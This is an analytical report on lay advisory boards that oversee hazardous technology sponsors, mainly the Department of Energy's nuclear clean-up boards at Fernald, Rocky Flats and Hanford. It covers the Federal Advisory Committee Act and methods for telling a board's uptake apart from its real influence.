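# Lay Public Advisory Boards and the Oversight of Technology Developers

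## What lay advisory boards are and how their influence can be judged

A lay advisory board is a standing panel of mostly unpaid people who sit as members of the public, not as experts, and who advise an organisation but cannot make decisions for it. That organisation is the board's sponsor, and it usually pays the board's costs. Most well-documented boards belong to hazardous sites such as nuclear weapons plants, oil terminals and chemical works. The US government created many boards during the 1990s. By early 1996 the Department of Energy had set up eleven at its nuclear sites and the Department of Defense about 200 at military bases, according to *Advisory Boards* (1996), a chapter in a federal committee's report on the clean-up of government sites.

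The record of these boards is evidence about whether people with no technical standing and no vote can change what a powerful and technically complicated organisation does. The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their work affects people far from any one site.

### How lay boards differ from other bodies

A regulator has legal power to set and enforce standards. At Rocky Flats, a former nuclear weapons plant near Denver, the Department of Energy needed the consent of the Environmental Protection Agency and the state of Colorado to change the 1996 clean-up agreement. The site's citizens' board could only make recommendations. A company's board of directors governs the company and is legally accountable for it. The directors of a chemical firm can dismiss its chief executive or close a plant, while a panel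 of the plant's neighbours can only ask them to do so.

An expert council also advises without deciding, but its members are chosen for their professional knowledge or standing. The US federal committee on long COVID, which features in WPSU's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), had fourteen members, most of them specialists in fields such as public health, lung disease and critical care. One member, Netia McCray, hoped to contribute her years of experience as a patient, so a single committee can include both expert and lay members.

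A public hearing is a single event at which anyone may speak. The Department of Energy relied mainly on hearings and comment sessions before it had boards. Weeks's *Advice – and Consent?* (2000), a study of those boards, reports that people had trouble getting information, entered the process late and could not tell whether their comments had affected anything. A public panel, such as the Berlin Climate Citizens' Assembly, lasts longer but is still temporary. A group of ordinary people, often chosen at random or to match the population, deliberates on a set question and then disbands.

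A standing board gives its members time to learn the site, get to know its managers and notice when a promise has lapsed. But the workload is heavy, and Weeks points out that if the sponsor selects members carelessly, the board may over-represent some views or be accountable to nobody in the public it is supposed to speak for.

### Why sponsors create them

Sponsors need some information that engineering can't provide. How clean a contaminated site has to be depends on what people will later do with the land, which depends on what the town wants and expects. For this reason, John Applegate, a former chair of the board at the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio, argued that future land use was a good subject for a lay board and that fine-tuning excavation plans was a bad one. Sponsors also hope that residents will more readily accept a decision if people like them have examined it first.

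The Department of Energy had also lost the trust of people living near its weapons plants. For decades, it and its predecessors had run the plants in secret and assured the neighbours that they were safe. In the 1980s, many of those neighbours learned that pollution from the plants had long been in their drinking water, or that radioactive releases had reached them through the air. According to Weeks, one purpose of the boards was to show that the department no longer relied solely on its in-house experts.

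The remaining motive is to keep lawsuits and protests from blocking decisions. Weeks writes that public participation at the department "is expressly meant to legitimize decisions" for this purpose. Opponents had already used lobbying and litigation to force changes in the department's environmental practices. But a board with that purpose invites the suspicion that it exists to manufacture consent to plans already made. In her 1969 essay on the "ladder" of citizen participation, Sherry Arnstein had already described "rubberstamp" advisory boards on which officials placed people in order to educate them or engineer their support. She used the term "placation" for arrangements in which members may advise but the powerful keep the right to decide. She put placation on the fifth of the ladder's eight rungs and counted it as a form of tokenism.

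Arnstein's classification ranks formal power, so it counts every lay advisory board as a token, whatever the board achieves. This seems too strong, because a board without formal power can still have an effect. A sponsor that fears a lawsuit has a reason to change its plans when a board objects, but it also has a reason to stage a consultation and change nothing. Judging the board's influence therefore requires looking at what the sponsor did as well as its motive.

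### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act governs most panels that advise the federal government, both lay and expert. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* explains that Congress passed the Act in 1972 because some committees were perceived as duplicative, inefficient and poorly overseen. The Act covered about 1,000 committees when the General Services Administration, which administers it, revised the rules in 2024, according to the agency's *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes*.

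The text now stands in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees* (2024). In plain terms, it works as follows:

- **Charter.** A committee may not meet until there is a charter on file that states its objectives, the official to whom it reports, its estimated yearly cost and how often it will meet.
- **Balance.** Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and there must be safeguards against improper influence on the advice by the appointing authority or any special interest.
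- **Openness.** The public may attend meetings, read the minutes and inspect the papers that went before the committee. The agency head can close a session on specified legal grounds, but must give the reasons in writing.
- **A federal officer in the room.** The U.S. Code bars a committee from meeting without a designated federal official, who also approves the agenda (except for committees that advise the President) and may adjourn the meeting whenever he or she judges that to be in the public interest.
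- **Advice only.** Unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, the decision on anything the committee recommends belongs solely to the President or a federal officer.

The Act does not place a duty to respond on the sponsors of most committees, meaning an obligation to answer advice in writing and give reasons for rejecting it. It requires something similar only for advice to the President. Within a year of a committee's public report to the President, Congress must receive a statement of proposed action or of reasons for inaction. A board that advises the manager of a nuclear site has no similar right to a response. *Advisory Boards* recommended that agencies tell their boards which advice they would carry out, which they would have to modify, and which they would reject and why, because community members sometimes stopped taking part when senior managers ignored their advice without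 explanation.

The same committee thought the Act was poorly suited to local boards. It called many of the administrative provisions "burdensome at best and intrusive in many cases", and reported that some communities thought the agency could abuse its power to approve agendas and adjourn meetings. The Department of Energy had put all its site boards under a single charter, while the Department of Defense had not chartered its boards under the Act.

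The Act also gives a board little security. Under the current regulations, eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), a committee normally expires after two years unless the President or the agency renews it. Members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, and the agency need not pay them. The long COVID committee, which was ended by email before it had met, was one of more than 100 science-focused committees that the second Trump administration has terminated. The stated reason, WPSU reports, was that they were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

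The regulations also exclude any committee that a non-federal body creates and the executive branch does not control. A company can therefore decide how open, balanced and independent its own advisory board is, unless another law or a contract limits that choice.

### Uptake and influence

To show that its board matters, a sponsor will usually count the recommendations it adopted. A board's uptake is the share of its recommendations that the sponsor says it adopted. Its influence, by contrast, is the difference between what the sponsor did and what the sponsor would have done without the board.

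Uptake and influence can differ widely, as an invented example shows. The residents' board at a chemical plant makes 20 recommendations in a year, and the company adopts them all, so uptake is 100 per cent. But the company had budgeted for all 20 measures before the board first met, and the members had picked them from a briefing by its managers. The board had no influence, because the plant would have been the same without it. At a second plant, the company adopts only one of the board's 20 recommendations, which is to move a chlorine tank away from a school. Uptake is 5 per cent, but this board did have influence, because the managers had planned to leave the tank where it was.

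Uptake can also understate a board's influence, because managers may drop a plan they expect the board to object to before anyone has drafted a recommendation. It can overstate influence if members learn to ask only for what they know they will get.

Real lists of adopted advice have the same defect. One recommendation that the Department of Energy adopted from its boards was to use the most efficient and cost-effective method of treating contaminated groundwater in Idaho, which saved over $6 million. The department might have chosen that method without the advice, and the saving alone doesn't show whether it would have. For most of the boards' advice, even this much information was missing because the department did not track what became of recommendations across its sites, an observer there told Weeks.

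### Process, outcomes and the missing comparison

Evaluators generally use two kinds of measure. Process measures cover how a board works, such as whether its members reflect the affected public, whether they get information early enough to use it, and whether the sponsor commits resources in proportion to the decisions at stake. Outcome measures cover results such as better decisions, greater trust or a changed plan. A survey that Weeks cites found that people involved in the nuclear clean-up valued both kinds and broadly agreed on seven signs of success, which ranged from full representation and mutual understanding to improved decisions and completion of the clean-up.

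Process is much easier to observe than outcomes, since anyone can count meetings or compare a membership list with a census. But a good process does not guarantee an effect, and surveys of the nuclear boards in 1996 and 1997 rated them higher on process than on outcomes. Outcomes are hard to attribute to a board. Trust may rise because a plant has started hiring, and a clean-up may improve because a regulator threatened a fine.

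Influence is the outcome that matters most here and the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe the same site in the same years without its board. Comparison with another site helps only a little, because a town with a long history of activism may produce both a forceful board and a nervous sponsor, and the sponsor might have given way to the town anyway. Managers often leave no record of what they intended before the board spoke, or record it in papers outsiders cannot see. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since the sponsor wants to look responsive and the members want to think their time was well spent.

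Most of the methodical work on judging influence concerns public panels, but it also applies to lay advisory boards. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, reviewed the literature and found three meanings of "impact": decisions that match the panel's advice, consideration of the advice during policy-making, and lasting change in the structure of government. Researchers usually look for the first by comparing the text of recommendations with that of later policy. Vrydagh (2023) objects that this treats a correlation between two texts as causation and ignores the panel's political context. He instead starts with what decision-makers already wanted and sorts a panel's influence into five types according to how its advice relates to that agenda.

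*Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* sets out the counterfactual test directly: would the decision have occurred without the participation? The paper answers it with process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs how a decision came about and weighs each piece of evidence by how well it separates the rival explanations. In the Bayesian version the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | the board mattered) / P(evidence | it did not).

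A match between a board's advice and the final plan is weak evidence that the board changed the plan. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 4 that it did, a probability of 20 per cent, and then finds a match. The chance of a match is 0.9 if the board mattered and 0.6 if it did not, because the members had heard about the plan from the sponsor. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, and the probability rises only to about 27 per cent. If she had instead found a dated internal memo in which managers abandon their earlier design because of the board's objection, and such a memo was ten times as likely if the board mattered, the probability would rise to about 71 per cent.

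Under this test, only a small share of the Berlin assembly's proposals had influenced policy decisions. Those few had encouraged policymakers, enriched existing policies or broken a deadlock. A standing board is probably harder to assess than an assembly, since the board and its sponsor adjust to each other over years and there may be no clear baseline from before its influence began.

### Money, information and competence

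Influence is hard to measure directly, so it helps to look at the resources a board has. Three recur in the histories of these boards.

A board needs money for a room, copying, travel and perhaps a facilitator, and considerably more if it wants a second technical opinion. *Advisory Boards* recommended that agencies pay for both, but that boards not spend the technical funds on additional sampling or on legal action, including expert witnesses. For the 1995 fiscal year, Congress authorised up to $7.5 million in technical assistance for members of the military boards, or about $37,500 per board if divided equally among 200 boards.

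Dependence on the sponsor's money also raises the risk of capture, the drift of a board towards the interests of the organisation it is meant to question. Political scientists often use the word more narrowly. In *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, it means that powerful factions intentionally bend public policy to the public's detriment. But a board can drift without anyone intending it if its members rely on the sponsor for staff and data and their town relies on the sponsor for jobs.

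A board can question only what it has information about. The nuclear boards got most of their information from the department and its contractors, and some complained that it came late or was of poor quality. Weeks found that classification had not significantly hampered the boards' access, but that the move to private contractors had reduced public access because a contractor could treat information as proprietary. For a board at a private company, proprietary claims are a greater concern than classification.

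The last resource is technical competence, the ability to understand what the sponsor discloses and to see what is missing from it. Training provides some, but members of the military boards typically received 10 to 15 hours, which is little preparation for reviewing documents on groundwater chemistry. The stronger remedy is independent technical review, a study by outside specialists whom the board selects and directs. Such a review requires money and the sponsor's data, so a board that lacks either of the other resources will struggle to get one.

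More competence is not always better for a lay board. When discussion becomes very technical, members who are not scientists or engineers may fall silent, and the sponsor loses the local judgement it wanted. But a board cannot keep to values and leave the science to others. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and policy, has pointed out that scientific judgements and policy choices in regulation influence each other. Even a seemingly technical figure, such as the amount of plutonium that may stay in the soil, depends on who will live on the land and how much risk they should bear.

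## Citizen boards at US nuclear weapons clean-up sites

The Department of Energy's boards are a good place to begin because the department created a dozen of them within about three years and then paid researchers several times to evaluate them.

The boards grew out of a troubled clean-up programme. In 1989 Energy Secretary James Watkins released a five-year plan for the weapons plants and promised to work more closely with the states and the public. By 1994 the Department of Energy was spending over $6 billion a year on the work, and a senator called the result "a grand and glorious mess" (quoted by Weeks). Officials also admitted that they had knowingly agreed to clean-up schedules they could not meet. The department now had to renegotiate those schedules. To do so, it needed local people to agree on what should be done first.

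The idea of local boards came from elsewhere in government. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment recommended them for the Department of Energy's major sites. The Environmental Protection Agency had been sponsoring informal round tables to reduce hostility between federal agencies, states, tribes and other interested groups. *The Environmental Management Advisory Board and the Department of Energy* recounts how these grew into a formal federal committee, better known as the Keystone committee after its host. The committee's members proposed boards of ten to twenty people who would be free to identify their own issues, with officials as non-voting members. They wanted the public to be involved before the agency responsible for a site and its regulators had settled matters between them.

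The first major trial began in August 1993 at Fernald, the Ohio uranium plant. The U.S. Department of Energy set up an umbrella board in June 1994, according to the *Site-Specific Advisory Board Final Guidance* (DOE and EPA, 1996), and 12 sites had local boards by 1996. Seven of those sites still have one, and the Portsmouth plant in Ohio has since gained one, bringing the total to eight.

### The charter and what it costs

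Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Advisory Board Charter*, filed with Congress on 31 March 2026, the eight local boards are legally chapters of a single committee with about 160 members. Most members must live or work in counties near a site. Members are unpaid and need no expertise. They serve two-year terms, normally for no more than six years in total. Employees of a site's contractors may join if neither their employer nor their union pays them to serve. The department's Assistant Secretary for Environmental Management appoints and can remove members.

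A recommendation usually starts in a subcommittee, whose creation the designated federal officer must approve. The subcommittee drafts the text but may not send it to the department. The full board first debates the draft in public and hears comments from the audience, then decides whether to adopt it. Alexander, Freeman and Cantrell (2013), in *DOE's Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board*, report that only the Hanford board in Washington state requires every member to agree, with rare exceptions. The board then sends its advice to the site manager or the Assistant Secretary. The chairs of the local boards also meet twice a year and can make joint recommendations on problems that several sites share.

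The U.S. Department of Energy promises on its programme page to consider every recommendation, respond in a timely manner and ask for advice well before its own deadlines. This amounts to a duty to respond, which the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not impose. But the charter contains no similar commitment, so the department could drop the promise without amending the charter.

Under the charter, boards also give advice "at the request of" the Assistant Secretary or the site managers. The permitted subjects are broad and include budget priorities and future land use, but read literally, the charter lets a manager keep an awkward question from a board by not asking it. The Keystone committee had wanted boards to choose their own issues, and in the early years the department gave them wide scope to define their missions.

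The programme costs about $2.9 million a year. Four federal employees account for $563,000 of this, and about $2.27 million goes on federal travel, meetings, administration and contractors. The remaining $89,000 or so reimburses members for travel and similar expenses. The total does not include the value of members' time. It works out at roughly $362,500 per board and $18,000 per member, of which the average member receives about $556 in expenses. The boards' annual cost is about 0.05 per cent of the $6 billion that the department spent on the clean-up in 1994, but this comparison gives only an order of magnitude because it mixes 2026 costs with 1994 spending. The boards cost about $4 million in the 2012 fiscal year, so their budget has since fallen by more than a quarter, even before adjusting for inflation.

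### What the early evaluations found

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) surveyed the boards in 1996 and 1997. PNNL is not fully independent of the sponsor, because the research institute Battelle operates it for the Department of Energy. PNNL measured the boards against six goals set by a steering committee of board and department representatives. Board members, and the officials and contractors who worked closely with them, answered a long questionnaire. Headquarters staff and members of the public who had attended meetings answered a shorter one, which left out the questions on internal procedure. The department counted a favourable response of 66 per cent or more as success, 50 to 65 per cent as an area for improvement and anything below 50 per cent as an area for concern.

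According to Weeks, the boards did reasonably well on process goals such as getting residents and officials to deliberate together. Only bare majorities thought the boards were improving the department's actions or increasing trust in it, which would put both results in the middle band. Most respondents did not believe the department carefully considered the boards' input. The surveys also showed that few members of the public knew what the boards were doing. Many respondents were judging their own work, so their doubts are stronger evidence than their praise.

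To find out why some boards did better than others, the department paid for a closer study. Bradbury and Branch (1999), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Local Site-Specific Advisory Boards*, reported on nine boards that researchers had visited between March and December 1998. On visits of three to five days they watched meetings, read minutes and the department's replies to recommendations, and interviewed members for about an hour each. They traced the quality of a board's discussions to six factors:

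- the community's history of civic activity, its unresolved conflicts and whether the site still did weapons work;
- how well the membership reflected the range of local people and opinions;
- whether members agreed on the board's purpose and were committed to finding common ground;
- leadership, facilitation and administrative support;
- contact with the wider public;
- the attention that senior officials and regulators gave to the board.

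The sponsor largely controlled the last factor, and members who got no positive feedback could turn hostile or apathetic, or leave. The study offers good evidence on what makes a board function, but much less on influence, which the researchers did not try to measure. They also did not visit Fernald, for scheduling reasons, so the study omits the programme's best-known success.

Weapons work made a board's task harder in ways that better chairing could not fix. At sites still in production, a board could advise on the clean-up but not on current operations, even if these added to the waste. Jobs depended on the department's contracts, and some observers told Weeks that people who wanted to stay on good terms with the department had captured these boards. Members replied that they gave tough advice. Several activists resigned, partly because they felt other members did not respect their positions.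 A local board could also miss opposition from further away. In 2000 the department cancelled a planned radioactive waste incinerator in Idaho after heated protests in Jackson, Wyoming, 150 miles from the site. Few people near the site had objected, apart from Idaho's small community of activists.

By the next evaluation, the boards were well established and their sponsor was losing interest. For *An Evaluation of DOE-EM Public Participation Programs* (2003), Bradbury, Branch and Malone visited seven sites in the first half of 2002, this time including Fernald. They examined how public participation had affected the issues on the agenda, the decision process, relationships and accountability, and found that all four depended on open disclosure of information. The boards had become a principal channel for informed involvement. Because the department's staff changed so often, board members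 had also become their sites' institutional memory and could remind new managers what earlier ones had promised.

But many of the people interviewed were uncertain, concerned or dismayed about the department's commitment. Headquarters had carried out a major review of the programme, drawn up plans to accelerate the clean-up and set site budget priorities without consulting them. They had no way to hold the department to its commitments, and they worried about depending on a single sponsor that could withhold information or abolish the boards. Savannah River in South Carolina was an exception, but the researchers had visited it before most of these changes.

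Weeks had already suggested that more representative boards might eventually receive some formal authority, such as the power to halt work they thought unsafe or to veto a proposal, subject to appeal. In one survey around Savannah River, 70 per cent of respondents believed they should be able to close facilities that were not operating properly. The 2026 charter keeps the boards "solely advisory".

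### Fernald

The Fernald plant made high-purity uranium metal from 1951 to 1989 on about a square mile, 17 miles north-west of downtown Cincinnati. It released about a million pounds of uranium into the surrounding area as dust and in liquids. Silos of extremely hazardous radioactive waste stood about a thousand feet from the site boundary. Local residents sued, and the Department of Energy paid substantial damages. It also paid fines to Ohio and accepted state oversight of its waste disposal. Site managers therefore wanted decisions they could carry out without another lawsuit.

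Applegate, who chaired the board, described its work in the *Indiana Law Journal* in 1998. The department hired Eula Bingham, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency, to select the members, recommend a chair and draft a charter, and it accepted all her recommendations. The 17 original members included neighbours of the plant, environmentalists, trade unionists, local officials, businesspeople, health professionals and educators. About a third had a high-school education, a third a college degree and a third a professional degree.

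Under its charter, the board was to address four questions: how people should use the land after the clean-up, how much contamination could remain, where the waste should go, and what to clean up first. The board hired its own technical consultant to prepare and present the information it needed, and used a simulation game, among other techniques, to work through the choices. Site staff once discovered that they had given the board wrong figures for soil contamination. They explained how they had collected the data and where the error was, and according to Applegate, this increased the members' respect for their candour.

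The contamination limits depended on how the land would be used, because that determines people's exposure to the contaminants. Applegate quotes an example from the board's consultant, Douglas Sarno. To reach the same level of risk, a clean-up might have to reduce a contaminant to 5 parts per million where people will live, but only to 20 where they will work. In November 1994 the board recommended ruling out housing and farming and allowing other uses. It also proposed contamination limits that would protect the aquifer from further pollution while keeping down the amount of soil to dig up.

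The hardest question was where to put the waste. Fernald's neighbours instinctively wanted all of it taken away. Returning the site to its original condition would have meant disposing of tens of millions of cubic yards of contaminated soil and other material, probably in dry western states where residents would not want it any more than they did. Burying everything on site was the cheapest and simplest option.

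The members found a compromise because a small part of the waste was several orders of magnitude more radioactive than the bulk. Shipping only that part away would remove most of the hazard without sending millions of cubic yards across the country. In July 1995 the board recommended doing this and placing the rest in an engineered disposal facility at Fernald. The board approved on-site disposal by 13 votes to 1, and its report set out both the majority's and the dissenter's arguments. All the other recommendations were unanimous.

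By 1998 the department had estimated that the recommendations would save more than $2 billion over the life of the project. Two years later, Weeks gave the department's figure as $3 billion and attributed it to the combined effect of on-site disposal of low-level waste, a less stringent industrial clean-up standard and a faster schedule. Applegate compared the saving with the board's support and administrative costs of about $250,000 a year.

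One official described the $2 billion as a saving against the department's original plans. The board can take credit for the whole sum only if the department would otherwise have carried out those plans, which is doubtful. Money was tight, everyone knew that burying the waste on site was cheaper, and the regulators might have agreed to some on-site disposal without a board. But the department, given its history at Fernald, could hardly have imposed a permanent radioactive waste facility on people who had already sued it. Carol Henry, a senior department official, told a presidential and congressional commission that public input had allowed the department to make decisions "it could never make unilaterally". Her statement is better evidence of influence than a match between the board's advice and the final plan, although it comes from the board's sponsor.

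The board most likely shaped the plan by making on-site disposal acceptable to the people who would have to live beside it. The dollar value of that depends on how long the dispute would otherwise have lasted, which neither Applegate nor Weeks estimates. The board would have justified its cost if it was responsible for even a very small part of the $2 billion, since a thousandth of that sum would have paid for it for eight years.

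Part of the saving came from leaving more contamination in the ground, so the advice suited a department that was short of money. The other two examples of adopted advice that Weeks lists, at Sandia in New Mexico and at Idaho, also saved money. The three cases therefore do not show whether the department would have followed a board that asked it to spend billions more.

### The 2,019 recommendations

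In December 2023, the U.S. Department of Energy reported in *With Over 2,000 Recommendations, EM Advisory Boards Are Integral to Cleanup* that its boards had made 2,019 recommendations and that it had fully or partially implemented most of them. This total combines the local boards with the Environmental Management Advisory Board, a separate body of subject experts and stakeholder representatives that advised on strategy from 1992 until it ended in 2026. Alexander and colleagues' earlier figures covered only the local boards.

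| Boards and period | Recommendations | In full | In part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local boards, 1994 to 2012 | 1,438 | 74% accepted | 16% accepted | 10% |
| Local boards, to September 2023 | 1,782 | 67% implemented | 17% implemented | 16% |
| Expert board, to September 2023 | 237 | 78% implemented | 18% implemented | 4% |

Pooling the boards barely changes the percentages. The expert board made only 12 per cent of the recommendations, and leaving it out lowers the share fully implemented from about 68 to 67 per cent. But pooling makes the headline number a poor measure of how much advice came from local residents.

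Comparing the two counts for the local boards reveals a bigger problem. The boards made 344 more recommendations between the first count and the second. If "accepted" and "implemented" meant the same thing, the number that the department adopted in full would have risen by only about 130, or 38 per cent of the new advice. So either the department became much less receptive after 2012, or it had accepted many recommendations that it did not fully carry out. Board members complained to Weeks in 2000 that the department sometimes accepted advice and then failed to act on it, which fits the second explanation. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

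The department judged its own performance in both counts. It must have counted the early years at least partly in retrospect, because in 2000 it was not tracking what happened to recommendations across its sites. A retrospective count is possible, since Bradbury and Branch found records of recommendations and official responses at the sites in 1998. But in its 2023 article, the department does not explain who classified the old cases, or how much of a recommendation officials had to carry out before it counted as partly implemented.

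The count also gives every recommendation the same weight, whether it concerned the disposal plan at Fernald, the department's role in continuing education for Idaho schoolteachers, or the wording of South Carolina's annual warning about eating radioactive fish from the Savannah River. According to Alexander and colleagues, who worked for the department and its contractors, members generally thought their boards were effective but doubted, despite the high uptake, that the department accepted their advice as often as it should.

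The figures do make it hard to argue that the department routinely threw the boards' advice away, but they measure uptake, not influence.

### The military's boards

The Department of Defense ran a far larger programme and kept better records. By 2000 it supported more than 300 Restoration Advisory Boards, which advised on cleaning up contamination at military bases. It gave them a handbook with sample agendas, recruiting posters and advice on awkward situations, such as members who dominate meetings. Weeks thought that the Department of Energy should at least match this effort, because its own hands-off approach had left some boards without clear direction.

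The military also reported to Congress every year on what its boards did and spent, using data it had collected since the 1996 fiscal year. For 1998 it recorded which interests the members represented, what kinds of advice they gave and how the boards' funding was changing. DENIX's *Restoration Advisory Boards*, a report from the late 1990s, used data from 297 installations. Its categories included "improved installation credibility" and new partnerships among interested parties.

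This gave Congress a view of the whole programme that the Department of Energy could not provide. But in 1998 the military was not yet counting how many recommendations it accepted, so its reports could not show even how often it took the boards' advice. A board can also improve its sponsor's credibility without changing anything at the base. The military managed and documented its boards better than the Department of Energy did, but the available data do not show that those boards had more influence.

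### Why boards drifted into technical detail

By 1999, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) had found that the Savannah River, Idaho and Oak Ridge boards had focused, or were seen as focusing, on technical questions at the expense of principles and values. The researchers warned that this defeated the boards' purpose, which was to help develop policies that a broad range of residents could accept.

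The drift had two ordinary causes. Many people with advanced scientific degrees live near weapons plants because they work for the department or its contractors, and they attend meetings because they understand the clean-up and have a stake in it. Officials also tend to present decisions in technical terms and to rely on statistical risk calculations that mean little to a lay audience. This favours the members who can follow them.

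Applegate proposed treating board members like senior executives, who need reliable summaries, answers to their questions and access to the detail if they want it, but not every measurement. Members could then concentrate on goals and values, such as which risks the town is prepared to accept.

Residents may also know facts that the experts do not. At Hanford, local tribes made baskets from reeds, which exposed them to contaminated soil and water in a way that risk assessors would not have thought of. Outsiders can also ask basic questions that specialists have stopped asking. Applegate cites a court case about a plan to store electricity by pumping water up to a lake above the Hudson River. The judges, who were not engineers, noticed that the scheme would use three kilowatts for every two it produced, and that neither the utility nor the regulator had addressed this. The utility eventually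 dropped the plan. The comparison is limited, however, because the court had the power to send the decision back, which a lay board lacks.

Ralph Phelps, a former chair of the northern New Mexico board, disagreed with those who wanted to keep the boards away from technical work. In the paper by Alexander and colleagues, he argued that an effective board needs both technical and non-technical members, and that even advice on well drilling benefits from someone who asks for simpler terms. His board held open discussions, field trips and a shared dinner at every meeting so that less technical members would feel able to speak.

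Fernald itself shows the risk of leaving technical choices to the sponsor. At the start, the board decided not to examine a plan to turn highly radioactive ores into glass, because a decision on it was imminent and the technology looked feasible and clearly better than the alternatives. Three years later, unexpected problems forced the site to rethink the plan, and the board took up the question. The choice had looked purely technical only because the experts were confident. A board that confines itself to values has to rely on the sponsor to say which technical questions are settled, and the Rocky Flats board was unwilling to do that for the limit on plutonium in the soil.

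## Rocky Flats and Hanford: an independent study won and a board restructured

Rocky Flats made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, and the work left plutonium and enriched uranium in the soil. The site is 16 miles from downtown Denver, and by 2000 development had come within a mile of its boundary. A growing number of people therefore had a stake in how much plutonium would stay in the ground.

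In the 1996 clean-up agreement, the Department of Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Colorado set an interim soil action level, the concentration of a radioactive material above which the agencies must act, for example by digging up the soil. They set it at 651 picocuries per gram, which means that about 24 atoms decay every second in each gram of soil.

To derive such a level, officials first choose the largest dose of radiation that a future user of the land may receive in a year. They then decide, as at Fernald, whether that user will live or only work on the land. A model estimates how much of the material gets into that person's body and what dose results from each picocurie per gram. The rest is division:

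action level = permitted yearly dose ÷ yearly dose from each picocurie per gram

The permitted dose is a policy choice. The level derived from it also depends on judgements about how people will live and what could go wrong on the site, so two competent teams can start from the same dose and arrive at very different levels.

### The Rocky Flats study

Many observers had expected a figure lower than 651, and the department had agreed to much lower figures at other sites. According to Weeks, the citizens' board wanted the soil eventually cleaned to 0.04 picocuries per gram, the region's background level, as the technology became available. Members also complained that the department had not involved the public in setting the level or adequately explained the assumptions behind it, which they needed to check the result.

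The board asked the department to pay for an independent scientific review. After some resistance, the department provided $500,000, about twice the Fernald board's annual cost. The board hired Risk Assessment Corporation, which had already done health and safety studies at nuclear weapons sites, and set up a separate panel to manage the contract and report progress to the public.

After 18 months, the firm concluded that the soil level could be no higher than about 35 picocuries per gram to keep the yearly dose within the site's agreed target of 15 millirem. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for harm to the body.) The firm's limit was about a nineteenth of the 651 picocuries per gram in the agreement. If dose rises in proportion to concentration, soil at the agreement's level would give a person about 280 millirem a year on the firm's assumptions.

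Although the board hired the firm, the firm does not seem to have simply given it the answer it wanted, because 35 is almost 900 times the board's own long-term goal. The comparison is imperfect, since the board wanted to return the soil to background and the firm calculated what a given dose limit required. But the board could defend the study's figure to people who did not share its preference for a spotless site. The firm's president, John Till, also said that adopting the lower level would not necessarily extend the clean-up much beyond its target date of 2006.

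### How much the study changed

When Weeks wrote in 2000, the department was still examining the firm's methods. In 2003 the three agencies amended the agreement, setting the level for plutonium at 50 picocuries per gram in the top three feet of soil and allowing higher concentrations further down. By then Congress had decided that most of the site would become a wildlife refuge, settling a question about future use that was still open in 2000.

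The new surface level was 92 per cent below the old one and fairly close to the study's 35. That match alone is weak evidence of the board's influence, because other pressures also favoured a lower level. The old level was hard to defend when compared with those at other sites, suburbs were spreading towards the fence, and the two regulators who had to approve its replacement might have insisted on a much lower number without the board.

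The refuge does not explain the lower limit, because refuge workers and visitors spend less time on the land than residents would, so the same permitted dose would, if anything, have justified a looser one. The study also gave all three agencies a specific alternative and showed the reasoning behind it. The board probably helped to bring the level down, but its contribution cannot be separated from that of the regulators. The agencies did not simply adopt the study's figure, and the looser limits for deeper soil allowed more contamination to stay below the surface.

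The board's influence on whether the study happened at all is much clearer. The department had resisted paying for it and had no evident reason to commission a review of its own number from a firm that somebody else would choose. Members who were angry about the 651 level still credited the department with funding the work.

The board controlled the expertise only after the department had agreed to pay for it. If the department had refused, the board would have had no study. Elsewhere, critics of the department obtained money in a way that depended less on its goodwill. According to Weeks, the department was setting up a $6.25 million fund under a 1998 legal settlement for independent citizen monitoring of technical questions in the clean-up, enough for twelve studies the size of the one at Rocky Flats. Some of the people Weeks cites doubted that the fund would change much, because they thought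 the department tended to ignore or discredit critical analyses.

### Hanford's warnings about tank waste

The Hanford board had no comparable study when it questioned a far more expensive decision. Hanford, in Washington state, has 177 underground tanks, which held about 54 million gallons of highly radioactive waste in 2000. Many tanks have leaked, threatening groundwater and the Columbia River. Between 1989 and 2000 the department spent about $3.5 billion on treating the waste, with repeated failures and delays.

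In 1995 the department endorsed a plan to privatise the work, partly because it lacked the technical skills for the project. A company would use private finance to build a plant that would seal the waste in glass. In 1998 the department selected British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), which was to treat at least 10 per cent of the waste by 2017 at an estimated cost of $6.9 billion.

The board was at first open to the idea, but it asked whether the technology would work, whether privatisation would be cost-effective and what the department would do if the plan failed. It also urged the department not to weaken its compliance with the Tri-Party Agreement, a legally binding clean-up agreement with the EPA and Washington state. Members complained that they could not see important decision documents or the assumptions behind the plan.

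When the department endorsed privatisation anyway, the board refused to support it. The board objected that the department had not ensured that the public was properly involved or shown what it had done with the board's advice. As the contract went ahead, the board pressed for extra deadlines in the Tri-Party Agreement and a plan to deal with funding shortfalls. Regulators and other critics also objected that the department had taken on so much of the financial risk that BNFL had less incentive to perform.

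In April 2000 BNFL submitted a proposal for $15.2 billion, more than double the earlier estimate. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson denounced the increase and said the department would seek new bids for the contract. The department had no ready alternative, although the board had asked for one from the start. Weeks earlier, the department had defended the private financing to the board.

The board had been right about the plan's weaknesses. It had asked in good time about cost and fallback options, the two points on which the plan failed, though it had not forecast the price and the regulators had raised similar doubts. Nothing in Weeks's account suggests that the board's questions changed the contract, and the department abandoned the plan only once the cost became clear.

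The outcome at Rocky Flats may have been different partly because its board had its own number to compare with the department's. At Hanford, the department and its contractor held the figures, and the board could only express concern about them. An independent cost estimate might have been harder to dismiss, but it would have required documents that the board was already failing to get, and money alone would not have solved that problem.

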